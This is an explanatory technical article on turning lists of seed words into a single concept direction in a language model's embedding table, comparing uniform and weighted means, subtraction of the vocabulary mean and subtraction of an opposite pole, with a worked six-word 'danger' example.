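# Turning seed-word embeddings into one direction: means, principal components and axes with confounds removed

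## From a list of seed words to one direction

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. Words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. A researcher who wants to find a concept such as danger inside the model can therefore combine the vectors of a few words that express it, say "dangerous", "deadly" and "risky", into a single direction. The researcher can use this direction to measure how strongly other words are associated with danger, or add it to the model's vectors to push the output towards the concept, which is called steering.

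The words on the list are called seed words, and the rule that combines their vectors is called the aggregation. The simplest rule takes the mean. Others subtract the vectors of opposite words, take the leading principal component, or project out unwanted directions such as sentiment. All of these rules start from rows of the model's embedding table, and much of their appeal is that they don't need a dataset of contrasting prompts.

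### The embedding table and two things it resembles

An embedding table is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Google's small model Gemma-3-1B has 262,144 rows of 1,152 numbers each, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), or about 302 million numbers in total. DeepSeek-V3-Base has half as many rows, of 7,168 numbers each. Training sets these numbers, and they don't change afterwards.

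*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) distinguishes three easily confused objects: the token's identifier (an integer), the table row that the identifier points to, and the contextual state that later layers compute. The word "bank" has the same row in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans; only the contextual states differ. The table therefore can't show which sense a word has in a given sentence, but it is convenient to use. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) point out in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that its rows are weights, not activations, so the relations between them are the same for every prompt and influence everything the model computes.

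Older methods such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector based on which words occur near which others in a corpus. Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, give 50 to 500 dimensions as the usual range and note that a single dimension typically has no meaning of its own. Most techniques for building concept directions come from this literature. A row of a language model's embedding table is also static, but it is the first input to a deep network, which can add information the row lacks, and it belongs to a token, which may be a fragment of a word. A technique that works on GloVe is therefore worth trying on a language model, but it may not work there.

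The unembedding matrix, at the output end of the model, also has one vector per token. The model takes the dot product of that vector and its final hidden state to get the token's score as the next token. Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie the two matrices, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate.

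Whether a model ties its input and output matrices strongly affects the directions built from them. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, a fully open model, one tied and one untied. In the untied run, a token's input and output vectors had an average cosine of 0.01, which means almost no similarity, and only 0.57 after the best linear map from one matrix to the other. The tied matrix resembled the untied output matrix (0.72 after such a map) more than the untied input matrix (0.53). The two runs used different versions of the training data, so tying may not explain the whole gap, but the older GPT-Neo and Pythia models showed the same order. A "danger direction" built from a tied matrix is thus largely an output direction, and one built from an untied model's output matrix does not carry over to its input matrix.

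### Dot product, cosine and projection

Three operations do nearly all the work. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

The length of a vector, written ‖u‖, is the square root of its dot product with itself. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

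Cosine similarity ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction) and does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

A direction d is a vector whose length does not matter, so the convention is to scale it to length 1. The projection of a word vector w onto d is then the number w · d, which measures how far w extends along d. The part of w that lies along d is the vector (w · d)d, and subtracting it from w leaves a vector perpendicular to d. Kozlowski and colleagues score a word on a scale such as kind–cruel by its cosine with the scale's direction, which equals the word's projection when its vector is also scaled to length 1.

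### Why a direction can stand for a concept

A network may not store danger as a direction. The idea that it might goes back to a 2013 observation that subtracting the word vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if the step from male to female were the same everywhere in the space. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) repeated the calculation with a language model's embedding table. Excluding tokens that contained "king", "woman" or "women", both "queen" and "girl" were among the 40 nearest tokens. In a vocabulary of many thousands, that is very unlikely to be chance, but it is a much weaker result than being the nearest token.

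The general claim is known as the linear representation hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one, and that language models represent days of the week on a circle. Relations that training texts mention often, such as country to capital, are linear, while rarer ones, such as company to chief executive, are not. They conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, place in the model, feature and dataset. They also distinguish two claims that are often made together. The first is that a concept can be read from a representation along a straight line, and the second is that the model uses that line to produce its output. Projections can support the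 first claim, but supporting the second requires an intervention.

For single-word vectors, the theoretical support for concept directions is stronger for output embeddings than for input embeddings. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaMA-2's unembedding matrix, the differences between paired words align when the pairs express the same concept and are nearly at right angles when they express different ones. The alignment is the informative finding because, as Lee and colleagues note, even random vectors are nearly at right angles in so many dimensions. The paper's theory covers only the last layer, so the existence of a direction for danger in an input embedding table is an assumption that has to be tested in each model.

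### From a word to a vector

A set of static word embeddings has one vector for "dangerous", but a language model's embedding matrix may have several rows for the word, or none. Tokenisers treat capitals, leading spaces and neighbouring punctuation as part of the string, and *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports 22 distinct tokens across variants of "strawberry" in GPT-4's tokeniser.

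In running English most words follow a space, and the tokeniser usually stores the two together. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, count only tokens with a leading space as whole words, because a token without one can also appear inside a longer word, as "ask" does in "task". By that rule GPT-4's tokeniser has about 24,600 English word tokens, or 17,700 when "walk" and "Walk" count as one. The variants of a word have related but different embedding rows. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports a cosine of about 0.5 between "run" and "RUN" after subtracting the vocabulary mean. It is therefore sensible to use the same form for every seed, normally lower case with a leading space.

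Some seed words have no single token. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped such words, which removed 59 of the 360 in their survey data. *Kronecker Embeddings* instead averages the rows of the word's pieces, which keeps the word but may distort its meaning. If a tokeniser were to split "harmless" into "harm" and "less", half of the average would come from a word that belongs on the list for danger. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how the model itself merges the pieces into a single vector inside its layers. It uses that vector to construct new table rows and compares them with the plain average as a baseline. For a list of ten or twenty seeds, dropping the word is safer because a substitute is easy to find.

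### A working model of a word vector

It helps to have a picture of what a row contains. The following one is a simplification, but every aggregation rule relies on some version of it:

word vector = part shared by all words + concept part + nuisance parts + noise particular to the word

In symbols, a seed word's embedding is w = m + a·c + b₁n₁ + b₂n₂ + … + e. The vector m is shared by the whole vocabulary, c is the direction of the concept, and a is the amount of the concept in this word. Each n is the direction of another property, such as sentiment, frequency or part of speech, and each b is the amount of that property in the word. The remainder, e, is specific to this word. Aggregating the seed words should keep a·c and remove the other terms.

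The additive form is a common assumption. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis in this form, writing a hidden state as the sum of one vector per concept. Reif and colleagues come closer to testing it. They computed the average offset between base words and their capitalised forms and added it to the base word's row. They then used Patchscopes, a method that prompts a model to put a vector into words, to interpret the sum with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters. The result was the intended form for 80% of words that have a capitalised token of their own, and for 72% of words that have none and so contributed nothing to the average. For plural nouns, the corresponding rates were 92% and 30%, and adding an offset almost always failed for derived words such as "walkable". Addition therefore describes some properties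 well, especially regular and very frequent ones, but we should not expect it to describe danger as well as it describes capitalisation.

The shared part can be large. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, trained models of 125 to 760 million parameters and found that the mean of all token vectors was 0.63 to 0.82 times as long as the average token vector. If the vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine between two tokens is roughly the square of that ratio, or 0.40 to 0.67 for words that may be unrelated. The cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which gives rare tokens relatively larger updates. Updates that would otherwise cancel across the vocabulary then add up and shift all the vectors in the same direction. When they changed Adam to scale updates equally for all tokens, the ratio dropped to 0.03 or less.

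Not every table has this problem. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) attributes the drift to the output embeddings, so one would expect it especially in tied tables. Guha's survey of dozens of open models mostly supports this. Nearly all the models whose average cosine between tokens was far from zero (typically 0.1 to 0.9) had tied matrices, although a few tied models had averages near zero. Computing the size of m takes little time and is worth doing before anything else.

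Frequency, one of the nuisance parts, shows up even in the length of the vectors. Lopardo and colleagues found that, early in training, vector lengths in the tied OLMo-1B increased with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased, while the input vectors of the untied model had barely changed in length.

### Stability and specificity

How can one tell whether an aggregation has kept the right term? Two measures are useful, and they answer different questions.

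A direction is stable if other seed words for the same concept would have given the same result. One can test this by building a direction from each of two seed lists for the concept, using the same rule, and computing the cosine between the two directions. The lists must share no words, since any word on both would raise the cosine by itself.

A direction is specific if it represents the intended concept and little else. If the true concept axis c were known, the cosine between the direction and c would measure specificity, and the square of that cosine would be the share of the direction's squared length that lies along c. In a real model c is unknown, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as agreement with human ratings or the absence of off-target effects, which are changes in other properties when someone steers with the direction. Kozlowski and colleagues found that these effects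 grow with the cosine between the steering direction and the other property's direction.

A direction can be very stable and carry nothing of the concept. Suppose someone draws two lists of ten words at random from a table like those of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk and averages each list. The lists have no topic. But the shared part m is in every word, while the other parts mostly cancel, and with r for the ratio of 0.63 to 0.82 the expected cosine between the two averages is about

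r² / (r² + (1 − r²)/10)

or 0.87 to 0.95. That would look like an excellent result to anyone who reported stability alone. Nuisance parts can do the same on a smaller scale. Words for danger are mostly unpleasant words, so two lists of them will agree on unpleasantness as well.

Directions can also be fairly specific to a concept without being stable across seed lists, but only up to a point. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.7 with the danger axis, and the rest of each is unrelated noise, their cosine with each other is only 0.49. Each points more towards danger than towards anything else, but the choice of seed list still matters a lot. Two directions that are very close to the same axis must also be close to each other. If both have a cosine of s with the axis, their cosine with each other is at least 2s² − 1, which is about 0.8 for s = 0.95. High specificity therefore guarantees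 stability, but the converse is false.

Someone still has to judge which associations count as confounds. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that directions in embedding tables overlap because the concepts overlap in human judgement, and that removing the overlap may distort them. If being bad is part of what "dangerous" means, a danger direction with sentiment removed represents a slightly different concept.

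### Six example vectors

A made-up table with four coordinates, each with a known meaning, makes the terms concrete.

| Word | Shared | Danger | Sentiment | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 4 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| deadly | 4 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| risky | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| safe | 4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| harmless | 4 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| secure | 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

The mean of the whole vocabulary is (4, 0, 0, 0), and the true concept axis is (0, 1, 0, 0). The vector of "dangerous" splits into a shared part (4, 0, 0, 0), a concept part (0, 2, 0, 0) and nuisance parts (0, 0, −1, 4), and its projection onto the concept axis is 2. The example has no separate noise term, which keeps the sums short. Frequency is the same for "dangerous" and "safe", for "deadly" and "harmless", and for "risky" and "secure". But sentiment is zero or negative for the dangerous words and zero or positive for the safe ones.

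Even with only six words, "dangerous" is closer to its opposite, "safe", than to "deadly". The cosine is 26/√(37 · 40), or 0.68, with "safe" and 16/√(37 · 33), or 0.46, with "deadly". Subtracting the vocabulary mean from all three vectors does not help. The cosines become 0.45 and 0, because "dangerous" and "safe" are both common words and "deadly" is rare. Stoltz and colleagues give another reason why real opposites lie close together: people write about poverty in much the same words as about wealth.

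In the example, we can read danger from the second column. A real table typically has thousands of unlabeled dimensions, and danger, if it has a direction at all, is spread over many of them. The researcher knows which word each row belongs to and has to derive the concept axis by aggregating the rows.

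## Uniform and weighted means of the seed vectors

The simplest aggregation adds up the seed vectors and divides by their number. For n seed words with vectors w₁ to wₙ, the result is the centroid:

g = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

This mean is uniform because every word has the same weight, 1/n. Social scientists use it widely with static word embeddings, and Stoltz and colleagues give several examples. Averaging "bank" with "river" or "money" produces a vector for the corresponding sense of "bank". Laura Nelson averaged words for gender with words for race to get centroids for groups such as Black women, and measured how close words about politics, the economy, culture and domestic life were to each centroid.

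### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Under the working model of a word vector, the centroid is

g = m + ā·c + b̄₁n₁ + b̄₂n₂ + … + ē

where a bar marks an average over the seeds. The shared part m is the same in every seed, so averaging leaves it untouched. The concept and nuisance parts settle at their average amounts. Only the noise reliably shrinks. If the noise terms are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The centroid's noise variance is therefore σ²/n. Ten seeds leave a tenth of the noise variance, which is about a third of the noise's length.

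How many seeds are enough depends on how long the noise is compared with the concept part. Suppose that m is already gone, that there is one nuisance direction at a right angle to the concept, and that the noise in a single word has squared length s². The centroid's cosine with the concept is then about

ā / √(ā² + b̄² + s²/n)

and the cosine between the centroids of two separate lists is about

(ā² + b̄²) / (ā² + b̄² + s²/n)

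The table below assumes a concept part of length 1, a nuisance part of length 0.5 and noise of length 3.

| Seeds per list | Cosine with the concept | Cosine between two lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| no limit | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Longer lists make the direction almost perfectly stable, but its specificity levels off at 0.89 because every list contains the same nuisance part. Beyond about twenty words, adding more words mainly increases agreement between lists.

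A noise length of 3 may be roughly right for language models. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) studied how 24 harm-related words change a model's hidden states. At the word's own position, 70 to 88% of the change was specific to the word. At the marker that ends the model's reasoning, the part common to all the words was twice as large as all the word-specific effects together. An embedding row is probably more like the hidden state at the word's own position. If so, and if the percentages are shares of squared length, the centroid of ten seeds would have a cosine of 0.76 to 0.90 with the part the words have in common, which would still include sentiment and other nuisances.

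Some of the noise comes from the training run and would change with retraining. For static embeddings, *Word Embeddings* (2020) shows that averaging two runs, after rotating one to align with the other, preserves the mean of the dot product between two words and lowers its variance. A researcher studying a language model usually has only one run, so averaging over seed words has to reduce this noise too.

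### Subtracting the vocabulary mean

In the six-word example, the raw mean of "dangerous", "deadly" and "risky" is (4, 2, −1, 1). Its cosine with the concept axis is 2/√22, or 0.43. The raw mean of the three safe words is (4, −2, 1, 1), and the cosine between the two means is 12/22, or 0.55. The danger mean is thus closer to the safety mean than to the concept axis. Since the means of opposite lists can have a cosine this high, a high cosine between the means of two danger lists is weak evidence that either mean represents danger.

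Subtracting the mean of the whole vocabulary, (4, 0, 0, 0), corrects this. Subtracting it from each seed gives the same result as subtracting it from the centroid, as long as the weights add up to 1. The danger centroid becomes (0, 2, −1, 1), and its cosine with the concept rises to 0.82. The cosine between the poles falls to −0.67, as expected of opposites. The centroid still contains some sentiment and frequency because the danger words also differ from the average word in those respects.

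Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, do the same with hidden states of Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts both text and images. They subtract the mean activation of 100 assorted words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge", because the shared component would otherwise dominate the cosines. They then generate images whose representation matches the centred vector of a single word. When told that the images generated from layer 1 showed animals, GPT-5 could name the animal in about half of them. A centred vector can therefore carry a recognisable concept as early as layer 1, even without averaging over several words.

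The mean of all rows in an embedding table is easy to compute, so there is no need to sample 100 words, but it is less obvious which mean to subtract. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Zipfian Whitening* that a plain average over the vocabulary is mostly an average of rare words, such as "rubato" and "monocyte", whereas a frequency-weighted average is mostly made up of common words such as "the" and "of". They tested both on static embeddings by comparing sentence similarities with human ratings. Subtracting the plain mean slightly lowered the score, from 46.2 to 45.2 for GloVe and from 57.0 to 55.9 for word2vec. Subtracting the frequency-weighted mean raised the score to 52.3 for GloVe and 58.8 for word2vec.

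This doesn't settle the question for seed words, because seed lists contain fewer common words than sentences do. Subtracting the mean of any reference set leaves the difference between the seeds and that set, including any difference in their nuisance parts. The danger words in the example have an average frequency coordinate of 1. If a frequency-weighted mean were (4, 0, 0, 3), subtracting it would give (0, 2, −1, −2) and reduce the cosine with the concept from 0.82 to 0.67. Subtracting the mean of a reference set as common as the seeds, (4, 0, 0, 1), would instead raise the cosine from 0.82 to 0.89.

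The best reference set therefore probably resembles the seeds in everything except the concept. For a language model, that suggests averaging over whole words of the same form and similar frequency as the seeds, rather than over every fragment, piece of code and foreign character in the vocabulary. This is an inference from the working model and still needs testing. In tables whose mean is close to zero, such as those Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with their modified optimiser, the plain vocabulary mean has little effect.

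### Weights and the effective number of seeds

A weighted mean gives some words more influence than others. With weights λ₁ to λₙ that add up to 1, the direction is

g = λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + … + λₙwₙ

and its noise variance is σ²(λ₁² + … + λₙ²), if the noise is independent and equally large in every word. A uniform mean of N words would have variance σ²/N. The weighted mean is therefore as noisy as a uniform mean of

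1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

words, which is the effective number of seeds. It equals n when the weights are equal and drops towards 1 as a single word takes over.

In the example, "dangerous" has by far the largest frequency coordinate. Weights of 0.2 for "dangerous" and 0.4 each for "deadly" and "risky" turn the centred mean into (0, 2, −1, 0.4), which raises the cosine with the concept from 0.82 to 0.88. The effective number of words is 1/0.36, or about 2.8 out of 3, so the weighting loses very little of the benefit of averaging. The weights can balance the frequency coordinates because "deadly" has a negative one and the other two words have positive ones. The sentiment coordinate is zero or negative for all three words, so without negative weights, the only way to eliminate it is to put all the weight on "risky". If every danger word is unpleasant, reweighting the danger words can't remove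 the unpleasantness, but subtracting a list of antonyms may.

### Vector length as a hidden weight

A uniform mean gives longer vectors more influence on the direction. It points the same way as a weighted mean of the words' unit vectors, with weights proportional to length. Once the vocabulary mean is subtracted, "dangerous" has length 4.6, "deadly" 4.1 and "risky" 1.4, so "risky" gets only 14% of the total weight.

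Scaling every centred vector to length 1 first removes this effect. *Guilt by Association* (2026) weights the seeds within each list equally, whatever their vector lengths, without computing a centroid. It averages a word's cosines with five female seed words, averages its cosines with five male ones, and takes the difference. For a single list, averaging the cosines ranks words in the same order as taking the cosine with the centroid of the unit vectors, so either method can be used.

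Whether scaling helps depends on what vector length reflects in the table. If longer vectors have proportionally more noise, scaling is sensible. If length reflects how strongly a word expresses its meaning, scaling gives the weakest words more influence. Length also varies with frequency, as Lopardo and colleagues found for a tied table, so leaving the vectors unscaled may unintentionally weight words by frequency. Yokoi and colleagues show that such weighting can be useful, because rarer and more informative words have longer vectors after frequency-weighted whitening of static embeddings. In the six-word example, scaling changes almost nothing. It shifts weight from "dangerous" and "deadly" to "risky", which reduces the share of sentiment and increases that of frequency, but the cosine with the concept stays at 0.82.

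One should subtract the mean before scaling the vectors, because a raw vector's length includes the part that all the vectors share. Someone who scales first has to subtract the mean of the scaled vectors, since the original mean was computed from unscaled ones.

### Giving less weight to noisy words

When some seeds are known to be noisier than others, the standard method is to weight word i in proportion to 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is its noise variance. These weights minimize the noise in the mean if each word contains the same amount of the concept. For three seeds with variances 1, 1 and 4, the uniform mean has noise variance 6/9, or 0.67, and inverse-variance weights lower it to 0.44. Dropping the third word lowers it to 0.50, which achieves most of the reduction without weighting the remaining two.

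The variances are unknown, and estimating a word's noise from its distance to the other seeds is circular. A word may be far from the others because it has an irrelevant second meaning, or because it covers a part of the concept that the rest of the list misses. "Toxic" would be the second kind in a list of words about violence, and giving it less weight would narrow the concept. Outside information, such as the number of senses a dictionary lists for a word, is safer.

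### Giving less weight to frequent words

The best-known weighting formula is based on word frequency. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, proposed to represent a sentence by a weighted mean of its word vectors, with the weight of word w equal to

a / (a + p(w))

where p(w) is the word's share of all running text and a is a small constant. They derived it from a model in which a sentence has a topic vector and the writer mostly picks words whose vectors point the same way, but some words turn up whatever the topic is. A very common word is therefore weak evidence about the topic.

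Yokoi and colleagues give p as about 0.059 for "the" and 0.000000035 for "isotropy". *Improving a tf-idf weighted document vector embedding* (2019) set a to 0.0001, which gives "the" a weight of 0.002 and "isotropy" a weight of almost 1. Such a drastic correction is sensible for sentences, but a seed list doesn't contain words like "the". If "dangerous", "deadly" and "risky" occur 50, 10 and 20 times per million words, their weights are 0.67, 0.91 and 0.83, which is close to uniform. Raising a to 0.001 puts all three weights above 0.95.

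The reasoning behind the formula doesn't carry over to seed lists either. Someone chose "dangerous" for the list deliberately, so its frequency is no reason to doubt that it belongs there. One could even argue for giving common words more weight, since rare words receive fewer updates in training and their vectors may be less reliable. *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings* (2025) does this. When a concept has several words in a language, as "car" does in Russian, it weights their fastText vectors by frequency when averaging them, so that the most common word has the most influence.

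The next table applies these rules to the centred danger words, using the invented frequencies above.

| Weighting | dangerous | deadly | risky | Effective number | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 0.82 |
| Scaled to length 1 first | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 2.2 | 0.82 |
| a/(a + p), a = 0.0001 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 3.0 | 0.85 |
| Chosen by hand | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.8 | 0.88 |
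| Proportional to frequency | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 2.1 | 0.58 |

Proportional weighting does badly here because it favours the word with the largest frequency coordinate. It would not cause this problem if the vectors did not encode frequency. Down-weighting common seeds therefore helps by reducing the influence of one nuisance direction, and projecting that direction out deals with it more directly.

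Even for sentences and documents, support for the formula is mixed. *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings* (2019) accepts that down-weighting common words works but argues that the formula's derivation contains several errors. *Improving a tf-idf weighted document vector embedding* found the formula slightly but consistently worse than an older one, inverse document frequency (IDF), which is the logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those containing the word. *PAC-Bayes Analysis of Sentence Representation* (2019) derives a version of IDF weighting by assuming that each word has a variance of 1/IDF, so that frequent words are noisier and get less weight. That assumption is plausible for words in a sentence, but a researcher who uses the weights for seed words needs a separate reason to believe it.

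The constant a must also be tuned. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes a later variant, uSIF, that avoids this by calculating the weights from word frequency and vector length.

### Equal weight per word or per category

Seed lists often cover the parts of a concept unevenly. If a danger list has eight words for physical danger and two for financial risk, a uniform mean gives the physical words 80% of the weight. Averaging within each category and then averaging the two results gives the categories equal weight. Each physical word then has a weight of 1/16 and each financial word 1/4, and the effective number of seeds drops from 10 to 6.4.

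Weighting the categories equally helps if they differ enough. Suppose each category adds its own component, with variance τ², to all of its words. In the uniform mean, the category components contribute (0.8² + 0.2²)τ², or 0.68τ², and the word noise contributes σ²/10. With equal category weights, the contributions are 0.5τ² and σ²/6.4. Equal weights give the smaller total when τ², the variance between categories, is more than about 0.31 times σ², the variance between words. Adding six financial words to the list would be better than either, since it balances the categories and increases the effective number of seed words to 16.

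The same issue arises on a smaller scale with near-duplicates. *Concept Embedding for Information Retrieval* (2020) builds vectors for medical concepts from a thesaurus in which each concept has several terms and each term several spellings, and one of its methods uses this hierarchy. In a seed list, "danger", "dangerous" and "dangerously" count as three words, but much of their noise is probably the same, so they should share the weight of one or two. The formula for the effective number doesn't account for this shared noise, so it gives too high a value for such lists. If every pair among ten equally weighted seeds had a noise correlation of 0.1, the list would be worth only 10/(1 + 9 · 0.1), or 5.3, independent words.

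Category weights also change what the direction means, and a variance calculation cannot determine which meaning to choose. Someone who wants a direction for danger as people usually talk about it may prefer the uneven mixture, provided that the list reflects usage and not just the order in which words came to mind.

### Tests of weighted against uniform means

There seems to be no published test comparing weighted with uniform means of seed words as concept directions, in static embeddings or in language models. The closest is in *Making Sense of Word Embeddings*, where Pelevina, Arefyev and colleagues (2017) built vectors for the separate senses of ambiguous words. For a word such as "table", they took the 200 nearest neighbours in word2vec, clustered them into groups such as furniture and data, and averaged each group. They compared a uniform mean with one weighted by each neighbour's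 similarity to "table", and the weighted mean was better at identifying the senses of nouns in Wikipedia sentences. They attribute this to the weights reducing the contribution of irrelevant words in some of the clusters.

If that explanation is right, similarity weights should help less with seed lists written by hand. An algorithm assembled those clusters and nobody had checked them, whereas a person who writes down ten words for danger can leave out the irrelevant ones. The weights are more promising for lists taken from a lexicon or generated automatically that are too long to read through. They would also need an anchor word, such as "danger", and the direction would lean towards that word's peculiarities.

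Recent work on language models uses the plain mean but doesn't test it. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) create artificial tokens that make a model follow instructions such as answering in French or in a certain number of words. Each token's vector starts as the uniform mean of the embedding rows of an instruction such as "Answer in French", and training then adjusts it. The trained tokens steer well, but training can correct a poor starting point, so their success is no evidence for the mean. Instructions also contain function words such as "in", so they would be a better place to try the formula of Arora and colleagues than a list of seed words.

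Without direct tests, the arithmetic is the best guide. Weights are useful when the seeds differ a lot in noise and outside evidence shows which ones are noisy, or when a known confound is positive in some seeds and negative in others, so that weights can balance it. For a short, hand-picked list, usually neither condition holds, and every weighting rule is one more setting to adjust. With two choices for the vocabulary mean, the option to scale or not, and four weighting rules, a single list produces 16 directions. If someone picks the direction that agrees best with the ratings of thirty words, some of its lead over the others will be luck. The uniform mean of centred vectors has no weights to tune, and another rule should replace it only if it does better on words that weren't used to choose the rule.

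## Subtracting an opposite pole

The centroid of a list of danger words contains a component that all word vectors share. Removing it by subtracting a reference mean requires choosing that mean. Subtracting the centroid of a list of safety words avoids the choice, because both centroids contain the shared component and it cancels. The resulting vector points from safety towards danger. The two lists are called the poles of the axis, and the vector of a seed word minus that of its antonym, such as "dangerous" minus "safe", is called an offset.

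### Three ways to take the difference

Call the vectors of the danger words p₁ to pₙ and those of their antonyms q₁ to qₙ. Stoltz and colleagues distinguish a paired and a pooled construction. The paired one subtracts each antonym from its partner and averages the offsets:

d = ((p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)) / n

The pooled one averages each pole and subtracts one centroid from the other:

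d = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n − (q₁ + … + q_k)/k

Pooling needs no partners, so the second list can have a different number of words, k. A variant of the paired construction scales each offset to length 1 first, which gives every pair the same influence on the direction:

d = ((p₁ − q₁)/‖p₁ − q₁‖ + … + (pₙ − qₙ)/‖pₙ − qₙ‖) / n

A researcher can also replace the mean of the offsets with their leading principal component.

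The paired and pooled constructions give the same vector if each word occurs exactly once and the offsets keep their original lengths. In that case k equals n. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so collecting the p's and the q's turns the first formula into the second:

((p₁ − q₁) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)) / n = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n − (q₁ + … + qₙ)/n

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the words are paired. Matching "dangerous" with "secure" instead of "safe" changes the individual offsets but not their mean. The same is true if one first scales the word vectors, rather than the offsets, to length 1.

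In the six-word example, the offset is (0, 4, −3, 0) for both dangerous–safe and deadly–harmless, and (0, 4, 0, 0) for risky–secure. Their mean is (0, 4, −2, 0), which has a cosine of 4/√20, or 0.89, with the concept axis. Subtracting the centroid of the safety words, (4, −2, 1, 1), from the centroid of the danger words, (4, 2, −1, 1), gives the same vector.

In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) built axes such as rich–poor from word2vec vectors and tried different pairings of the opposing words. They found that the pairing had a minimal effect on how well an axis predicted human ratings. This is because they averaged the offsets without rescaling them, so a new pairing could change the axis only by repeating or dropping words.

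Repeating a word across pairs changes the result, because the word is counted once for each pair. If "safe" is the antonym of all three danger words, the second pole consists of that single word. The difference becomes (0, 4, −3, −3), and its cosine with the concept drops to 0.69.

Scaling the offsets makes the pairing matter too. The risky–secure offset has length 4 and the other two have length 5, so scaling increases the influence of risky–secure. This is the only pair that doesn't differ in sentiment, and the cosine with the concept rises to 0.91. If the words are paired differently, the offset lengths change and some of the frequency difference comes back.

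| Construction | Direction | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Danger mean minus vocabulary mean | (0, 2, −1, 1) | 0.82 |
| Paired or pooled difference | (0, 4, −2, 0) | 0.89 |
| Scaled offsets, original pairs | (0, 0.87, −0.40, 0) | 0.91 |
| Scaled offsets, dangerous–secure, deadly–safe, risky–harmless | (0, 0.65, −0.30, 0.21) | 0.87 |
| Danger mean minus "safe" alone | (0, 4, −3, −3) | 0.69 |

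Scaling is sensible if the longest offsets come from badly matched pairs, which differ in frequency or topic as well as in the concept. It does harm if an offset is short because the two words have nearly the same embedding. Such an offset is mostly noise, and scaling gives it as much influence as the offset of a clearly opposed pair.

### What cancels and what stays

Under the working model of a word vector, the difference between the poles is

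d = (ā_P − ā_Q)·c + (b̄_P − b̄_Q)·n₁ + … + (ē_P − ē_Q)

where the subscript P marks an average over the danger words and Q an average over the safe words. The shared part m has gone. Each of the other terms depends on how much the two lists differ in that property.

Frequency cancels in the example because both lists have an average frequency coordinate of 1. Choosing an antonym of similar frequency for each danger word produces two lists that match in average frequency, so pairing is a useful way to choose words even if it has no effect on the arithmetic. It also balances parts of speech by matching adjectives with adjectives. Pairs such as unsafe–safe and unprotected–protected are riskier because every word at one pole has a negating prefix, and the table may contain a common offset for that prefix, much as Reif and colleagues found for capital letters.

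A language model's tokeniser can upset this balance. If "hazardous" has no single token and the researcher drops it, the paired construction also loses the word's antonym. The pooled construction can keep the antonym, but the lists may then no longer match in frequency.

Subtracting the safe words doesn't cancel sentiment, because the danger words have an average sentiment of −1 and the safe words an average of 1. The difference is −2, twice the original value. The concept coordinate also doubles, from 2 to 4, so sentiment stays half as large as danger. The improvement from 0.82 to 0.89 comes entirely from cancelling frequency. To remove sentiment by subtraction, the second pole would need words that are as unpleasant as the danger words but safe, such as "dull", "dreary" and "tedious". The axis would then run from boredom to danger, so boredom would become a new nuisance direction.

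The subtraction also adds the noise of the second list. With n words in each list, the noise variance rises from σ²/n to 2σ²/n. But if the safe words lie as far from neutral as the danger words, the concept part doubles in length and its squared length quadruples. The ratio of squared concept length to noise variance is then the same as for a single list of 2n words. If each pole has ten words, and each word has a concept part of length 1, noise of length 3 and no nuisance parts, the expected cosine with the concept is 0.83. The ten danger words alone would give 0.73 after perfect centring.

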